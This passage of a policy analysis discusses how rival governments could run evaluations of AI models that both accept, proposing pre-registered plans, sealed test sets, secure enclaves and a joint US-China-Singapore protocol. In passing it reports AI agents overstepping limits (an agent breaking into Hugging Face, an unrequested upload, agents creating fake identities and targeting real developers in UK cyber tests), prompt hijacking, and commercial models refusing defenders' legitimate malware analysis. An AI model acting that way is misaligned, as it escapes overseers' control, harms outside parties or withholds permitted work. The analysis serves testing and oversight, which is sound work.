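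The European response to the OpenAI incident covered AI agents from any country. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's July plan on AI and cybersecurity followed several cases in which agents acted outside their tests, including the attack on Hugging Face. The plan includes the shared testing platform, and ENISA was testing OpenAI's newer model two months later.

The cases are too different to show a double standard. Nobody had accused Kimi K3 of attacking anyone, and the American threats were about copying. The governments were also different, and the EU has no AI industry on the scale of America's to defend against either country.

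The attempted upload by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is a closer match for the OpenAI case, since both models did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agent did more harm, because it broke into a real organisation's systems, whereas Cohere's test environment blocked Qwen3.8's upload. Yet Cohere's co-founder warned that Qwen models in general might contact servers in China, while the Commission treated the OpenAI attack as a problem with agents. That difference may be partly due to origin, and partly to Cohere selling competing models and the Commission wanting access to OpenAI's.

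### Separating the possible causes

CAISI's evaluations came too late to have caused the 2025 restrictions, but that doesn't show that officials would have ignored test results if they had been available. Stronger evidence that test results drive decisions would be a government lifting a ban after a Chinese model tested well, or restricting an American model after it tested badly. South Korea's reversal is the nearest example in the table, but it depended on privacy terms rather than on how the model behaved.

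Companies' choices don't clearly show whether origin matters to them, because most popular Chinese models are also cheap and open-weight. A company may choose one to save money despite concerns about its origin, or refuse one only because it has no staff to run the weights. Researchers could learn more by comparing two Chinese open-weight models with different test results. CAISI reported on 17 July 2026 that public hijacking attacks had failed against Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek's models had done badly in its earlier tests. If buyers paid attention to these results, GLM-5.2 should have gained customers from DeepSeek after the report, and OpenRouter's weekly figures might show it.

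Even that comparison is flawed, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before CAISI's report and could have drawn customers away from both. Researchers would need to compare several pairs of models, with reports published at different times, and account for price changes. They would still miss companies that download the weights and run them privately, and these companies most need to know how easily an attacker can hijack a model.

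## Evaluation practices that rival governments could both accept

Evaluators can make their findings harder for a rival government to dismiss by changing how they plan, run and publish their tests. Seven practices would help, and none requires either government to trust the other's motives. Evaluators have tried most of them separately, but no published test by American and Chinese institutes combines them. The practices suit open-weight models and public tests best. Secret tests need extra technical protection, much of which is still experimental.

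### Planning the test and choosing the models

An evaluator that fixes its test plan before seeing any results can't pick benchmarks afterwards to favour its own country. The plan needs to cover the analysis as well as the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag depended partly on how CAISI weighted five subject areas, and a sceptic would reasonably distrust a weighting that an evaluator announced only after seeing the results. In its guidance AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators state which model they use to analyse the results.

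CAISI says it chose the V4 Pro benchmarks in advance, but outsiders have to take its word for this. Next time, it could prove this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its plan on the day it finishes the plan. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the plan, but anyone could later check that the released plan matched it. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the convenient one, so a public register would have to list every hash and require the evaluator to release the plan behind each one. Leading medical journals have had a similar rule since 2005, refusing to publish most clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance.

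A strict evaluation plan would prevent evaluators from correcting their settings after the first run. Japan's AI Safety Institute made such a correction and raised GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score from 4% to 52%. A better rule would let evaluators amend the plan if they publish the reason and both scores, so that readers could see whether the corrections always helped the same country.

An evaluator can answer the complaint that it looks for faults only in foreign models by running the same tests on domestic ones. To answer it fully, CAISI would have to publish reports about American models instead of using them only as references. The main drawback is political, since the developer of a closed model can withdraw its consent after a bad result. UK AISI already publishes on both American and Chinese models.

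Even identical tests can favour one side through their scoring. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that it then used a Chinese open-weight model. An evaluator that counted every refusal as a success would give the American models credit for refusals that hindered the defenders. A test that both governments could accept should include legitimate requests from defenders and also count unnecessary refusals.

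### Showing the work

Published prompts, settings and logs let outsiders find honest mistakes as well as bias. The Japanese staff found their error in the logs, and someone who saw only the 4% score could not have known about it.

Publishing full logs is risky because the log of a successful hacking test contains working attack code, and developers may train future models on the published prompts. An evaluator can avoid both problems by instead publishing a table of the number of attempts, tokens, tool calls and refusals for each task. Such a table would have shown that GLM-5.3 was rarely submitting its exploits in the first Japanese run. The evaluator should also publish the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, because the same model can do much more with a better one. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British software Inspect, so evaluators in rival countries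 could exchange settings in a common format.

Letting the developer comment on a draft makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the tester ran the model badly. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, routinely asks them for comments and prints these in its reports. Huawei had more influence, with a seat on the board that approved the British inspectors' findings, yet those findings were still harsh. An AI evaluator could give the developer two weeks to point out wrong settings. The evaluator could then publish the reply unedited and keep the final decision. Two weeks is too slow for Remler's 72-hour deadline, but the evaluator could issue preliminary results first.

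Chinese companies must report software vulnerabilities to their government first. If the tested model had found a new flaw in, say, a web browser, sending the draft to a Chinese developer could give Chinese intelligence early notice of it. A Chinese evaluator would have a similar worry about what an American developer might tell the NSA. Evaluators should therefore report any new flaw to the maker of the affected software and leave it out of the draft.

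### Third countries and mixed teams

An evaluator from a third country has less reason to favour either rival. Its agreement with an earlier finding is stronger evidence the more independently it works. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of reporting a weakness that does not exist. If their errors are independent, the chance that both report it is 4%. If all their errors come from a shared faulty test, the chance is still 20%. The third-country evaluator should therefore repeat the original tasks and also write some of its own.

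Japan's ExploitBench work shows that such replication is practical, but few governments have the staff and computers for it, and most that do are American allies. Beijing may find Singapore easier to accept, since staff of both Chinese and American companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

Mixed teams address a different suspicion, that something improper happened during the test. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own instruments on site to measure one of the other's underground nuclear explosions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification. In AI, mixed teams have so far come mainly from allies, as in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

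A joint Chinese-American team would be much harder to arrange. Export controls make it risky for American staff to exchange technical information with some Chinese institutions. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint work could let a hostile participant do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

The United States and China could begin with coordination, which Bucknall and colleagues define as pursuing the same goal independently and in parallel, as distinct from collaboration, in which parties work jointly. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same public tasks on the same model weights in its own building, then exchange scores. This would reduce suspicion less than a mixed team would, but nobody would need a visa or access to the other side's computers.

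### Separating results from advice on suppliers

If the same office measures a foreign model and decides whether to ban it, critics will suspect that it made the decision first. The international network's guide to good practice already does not cover how to interpret results. Governments could do the same by publishing the measurements in their own document and leaving any advice about suppliers to another office.

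Washington has mostly moved in the other direction. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for outside assessors because nobody with the right expertise is now in a position to catch the agency's errors. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessors would be a better check on the NSA, but the Defense Department would choose them, so they would do little to persuade Beijing.

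According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. Buyers need test results, and completely separating evaluation from purchasing would make CAISI's work less useful to them. As a practical compromise, CAISI could report a hijacking rate and the purchasing office could decide what rate it will tolerate. The office could still exclude a supplier because of its country, but it would have to give that as its own reason.

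### The network's joint testing exercises

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have published three joint exercises that show even friendly governments struggle to get comparable results. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the academic knowledge of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent answers about a given text, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, and in how a host had optimised the model to run more cheaply, could affect the scores.

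The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safeguards in different languages. For the language tests, the institutes ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The institutes also compared AI models' grades with those of human reviewers and found that the models' reliability as graders varied. An evaluator that tests and grades only in English may therefore misjudge how a model behaves for most of its users, as CAISI's tests of political slant also suggest.

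The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists nine participants, all the network's members except the United States. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two others judged them. Human reviewers, who could see the AI judges' verdicts, then marked the same behaviour. Access to the verdicts may have made the reviewers more likely to agree with them, so this is weaker evidence about the judges than blind marking would have been.

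The participants in the joint testing exercise were more interested in how to test models than in ranking them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the aim as aligning their approaches to testing agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names outside researchers who contributed, including CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, so not all the contributors were government staff.

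Only three of the nine participants ran the cybersecurity tests, one of them the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so the exercise did not produce nine independent replications. An institute that translates prompts is much less able to catch an error than one that designs the tasks and runs the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of the exercises by recording separately who had authority over the design and whether each institute ran the models. A government that wants Chinese readers to take its joint results seriously should publish the same information.

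The United States took part in the first two exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published exercise after the third. CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model in September 2025, two months after the third exercise, so the network has not used this method to check any of CAISI's reports on China.

China has been outside the network from the start, although the second exercise covered its main language. It can use much of the network's work without joining. A Chinese institute can follow the public guide, run its tests in Inspect and publish results that members can compare with theirs. But it can't vote on the guide's contents or join the exercises as an equal, and Beijing may be reluctant to endorse a standard it had no part in writing. Inviting China to observe one exercise, or to run a public test in parallel, would be a smaller step than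 membership. CAICT's call in July 2026 for organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks gives the network a reason to extend such an invitation.

### Checking a secret test

Evaluators keep some tests private to stop developers from training on the questions and to avoid spreading dangerous information. As a result, Chinese readers cannot check CAISI's scores on PortBench and HijackEval. Three methods could help with this problem.

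The simplest practice is a sealed test set. A trusted host keeps the questions, runs every model on them and releases only the scores. NIST has tested face recognition this way for many years, running developers' software on photographs the developers have never seen. Chinese companies took part, and in 2018 software from the Shanghai company Yitu was among the best. Yitu advertised the result, although an American agency had run the test. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Yitu on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. The US government could publish Yitu's good result without treating the company as a trustworthy supplier.

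Sealed sets are a mature method, and NIST says it is now starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed. But sealed sets require everyone to trust the host. A neutral reviewer can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of questions and answers. If 10% of 300 questions were badly scored, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If 1% were badly scored, the sample would miss all of them more than 70% of the time. The host can also publish old questions once it has written new ones to replace them.

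Secure computing environments let two parties run a test together without giving each other their secrets. On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research into evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential because of intellectual property, data protection or national security. The work will use OpenMined's program PySyft, which lets an outsider submit code to run on data that stays on its owner's computer. The owner approves what the outsider receives. With a private benchmark, for example, a foreign evaluator could submit scoring code and receive the totals without seeing the questions. The agreement covers research, and NIST names no foreign evaluator that has used the system to check a CAISI result.

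The computer's owner could still cheat in such an arrangement. A secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, offers more protection because even the owner can't easily read that data. The enclave can also issue a signed record of the program that ran. The Chinese side could load a copy of the weights, the American side could load the test, and both would receive the score and the signed record.

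Companies already sell suitable processors, but these have been tested less thoroughly against hostile governments than against ordinary thieves. In 2025 academic researchers extracted keys from several of them using equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access. Neither rival would want the testing machine in the other's building, so a third country would have to host it. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A shared testing machine might therefore need an exemption.

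Cryptographic proofs would require the least trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. CAISI could publish hashes of a model's weights file and a secret test, announce a score of 44%, and attach a proof that the model with those weights earned that score on that test. A Chinese laboratory could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the questions.

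Proving that a large model processed its inputs correctly is far from practical. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo published zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes to prove this for one input to a model with 13 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models are many times larger. Tests can also involve a lot of text, and GLM-5.3 used about 11 million tokens on average to reach the first level of attack in the Japanese tests. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens and took 15 minutes, 11 million tokens would need 5,500 proofs and about 57 days, even for the smaller model. A proof also would not show whether the questions were fair.

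Bucknall and colleagues list verifiable audits among the subjects that rivals could research together. They point out that one side might plant a weakness in a jointly developed verification system so that it could pretend to comply later. To address this, they propose developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation on a safety topic would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information or give a hostile partner an opportunity for harm. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. This ranking is a reason to be wary of exchanging whole test collections, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas.

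A developer can train a model on an automatically scored hacking test by rewarding the attempts that succeed, so 500 good private tasks would be useful to a rival that wanted a better hacking model. Tests can also reveal information about their authors. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating how AI attacks could affect a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which a government would not want to give a rival.

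Other parts of an evaluation are much safer to exchange. Governments can agree on how to report the number of attempts and the margin of error, and share advice on keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, without making any model better at hacking. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol acted without permission in 10 of 122 test runs at the British institute. They created fake identities and targeted real developers, though the institute found no real-world harm. China and the United States would each benefit if the other kept its agents from escaping onto the internet during tests.

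Sharing of this kind has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had the devices too.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more optimistic about cooperation on risk assessment than Bucknall and colleagues are about evaluations, although Yoshua Bengio helped write both documents. The two positions are compatible if rivals share methods and results but keep dangerous test tasks private. For most cyber tests, this would mean using public tasks and flaws that software makers have already fixed. For biological tests, it may mean sharing only the list of subjects covered and the total scores.

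### The talks between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They announced no joint tests that autumn. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave nearly the same account of the agreement, apart from the dialogue's name. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

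A more serious gap is that, as Berkowitz notes, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The year before, Bucknall and colleagues had proposed a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom. Agreeing on a definition would reveal few secrets, so it would be a sensible early task for the dialogue. For example, the two governments could discuss whether they would expect a call if a test agent attacked a foreign company.

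Trump's position has been inconsistent. A week after the September summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in prepared remarks that the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest either government has come to an official exchange on evaluation.

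Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's official account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for stronger cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy. He also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two positions are compatible because the governments could agree on how to run a test without accepting a global rule about who may release a model.

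Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military decisions. Neither it nor AsiaOne mentions the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected. In the same interview, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

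Unofficial contacts have produced more detail on testing. The scientists' dialogues, the biological testing group and the Shanghai workshop in July 2026 all brought Chinese and foreign experts together on evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-authors. Researchers who already work together could try out a shared test before either government had to endorse it.

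### A protocol for testing one model

Suppose a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, and CAISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Singapore's AI Safety Institute agree to measure how well it can attack computers. They also test an American open-weight model of similar ability, so that the exercise doesn't single out China. They could proceed like this:

1. Each evaluator downloads both models and publishes a hash of each file. Matching hashes show that all three have the same weights.
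2. They agree to use the 41 public ExploitBench tasks, with five attempts at each and the same token limit, and publish the plan, including the statistical rule for deciding whether two results differ.
3. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory each write 20 secret tasks about recently repaired flaws. They publish hashes of the task files and give the tasks only to Singapore.
4. The developers recommend settings. All three evaluators try these on a few practice tasks and compare the logs.
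5. Each evaluator runs the public tasks in its own building, on a network with no internet connection. Singapore also runs both secret sets.
6. Each evaluator publishes a hash of its results before it sees the others', so that nobody can adjust a score to match.
7. The evaluators exchange results and investigate any large differences.
8. The developers have 14 days to comment on the settings and the analysis.
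9. The evaluators publish a single report in English and Chinese, with the developers' comments and without advice on suppliers.

The closed network in step 5 is essential. Each evaluator would make 410 attempts at the public tasks across the two models. If agents acted without permission as often as they did in the British tests, they would do so in about 34 of those attempts.

| Material | Who sees it |
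|---|---|
| Weights, public tasks, settings and final scores | Everyone |
| CAISI's secret tasks | CAISI and Singapore |
| Shanghai's secret tasks | Shanghai and Singapore |
| Full logs of the public tasks | The evaluator that ran them, and the other two for disputed tasks |
| Successful attack code | Only the evaluator whose test produced it, unless a dispute requires Singapore to examine it |
| Number of attempts, tool calls and refusals for each task | Everyone |

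Singapore would report the scores on the two secret sets separately, because an average could hide a large effect from the choice of tasks. For example, if the Chinese model solved 40% of CAISI's tasks and 10% of Shanghai's, the average would show only 25%.

Suppose that CAISI records 62 successes in 205 attempts by the Chinese model on the public tasks, or 30%, and Shanghai records 49, or 24%. If the two tests were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the evaluators would publish both figures and investigate no further. If Shanghai had recorded only 29 successes, or 14%, chance would produce such a gap about once in 10,000 comparisons, and the tests would almost certainly differ in some way. These calculations probably overstate the effect of chance slightly, because they treat every attempt as independent even though both laboratories use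 the same tasks.

To find the cause of the larger gap, the evaluators would first compare hashes and settings, then exchange logs for the five tasks where their results differed most. Singapore would rerun those tasks with each laboratory's set-up. If CAISI's set-up produced more successes on Singapore's machines too, the difference would come from the set-up, and the report would explain which setting mattered. If Singapore could reproduce only one laboratory's result, the other laboratory would have to either rerun its tests with observers present or let the report state that nobody had reproduced its figure.

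If the three evaluators cannot explain why their scores differ, the report should give all three scores and describe the causes they have ruled out. The evaluators should not settle a dispute by voting, because a two-to-one vote would look political to the loser and would hide information that readers need.

### The case against an agreed test

A sceptic in either capital could say that this protocol would work only where governments need it least. It covers public weights, repaired flaws and behaviour that is easy to score. It can't detect a well-hidden backdoor, show what Beijing might order a company to do next year, or give China access to the closed American models that worry its security ministry. It might also do harm if an AI supplier used a joint report with three governments' names on it to reassure customers about risks that nobody had tested.

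The sceptic is right about what the protocol leaves out, and the report would have to state those limits prominently, for example that 205 attempts would probably miss any behaviour that appeared in fewer than about one attempt in 300. But governments and buyers also disagree about things the protocol can measure. The claim that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack as American ones still comes only from CAISI, an American agency. The same procedure could test that claim if planted instructions replaced the hacking tasks. If a Chinese laboratory got a similar result, buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could no longer attribute the finding to American interests. If the laboratory got a different result, CAISI would have a reason to look for a mistake.

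The Joint Verification Experiment was just as narrow. It measured the size of explosions, not whether either country intended to use its weapons. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting underground tests in 1974, but for years they could not agree on how to verify it. They ratified it in 1990, two years after the experiment, with new rules that let each side take measurements at the other's test sites. There is no AI treaty that needs a method of verification, so an agreed test would have less immediate effect. But it would cost very little by comparison, and if the model's weights are public, the three institutes could begin without waiting for Trump and Xi to agree on anything else.
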